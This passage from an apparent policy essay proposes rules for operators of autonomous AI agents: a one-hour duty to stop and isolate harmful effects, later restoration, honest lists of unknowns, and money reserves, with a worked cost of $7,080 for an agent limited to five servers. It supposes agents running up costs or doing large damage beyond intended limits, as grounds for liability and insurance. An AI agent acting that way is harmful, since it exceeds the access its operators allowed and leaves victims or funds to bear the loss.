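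The duty should therefore specify the required results and let operators choose the method. The one-hour limit covers stopping and isolating, which an operator can usually do by pausing a queue or cutting off a network. Restoration has a longer deadline and starts only after someone has saved the current state. An operator should also be allowed to leave an effect in place if undoing it would do more harm, provided the closing record gives the reason. Operators could use this exception to avoid work, so a regulator would have to examine those reasons critically.

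The list of unknowns raises the problem that *AI Debris* identifies, in which a careful operator gives its critics a list of weaknesses while a careless one reports none. Regulators could refuse to treat an honest entry as proof of fault, and impose heavier penalties when an operator leaves out a gap it knew about. Victims should still be able to claim for harm they can prove by other means.

Small companies may be unable to set money aside. They can lower the amount by limiting the agent. In the earlier example, an operator whose agent could rent 50 servers over a weekend needed $16,800. With a limit of five servers, the sum is:

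5 × $3 × 72 + 40 × $150 = $7,080

Most of the remaining cost is the outside engineer's time, which tested undo steps would reduce. A small operator could also buy insurance or join a shared fund, and a volunteer who publishes a free tool without running it should have to provide documentation but not money. None of this covers the rare case in which a tiny company's agent does millions of dollars of damage. A public fund, a larger supplier or the victims then bear the loss. If legislators don't want the victims to pay, they have to choose between the fund and the supplier before allowing small operators to give agents enough access to do that much damage.
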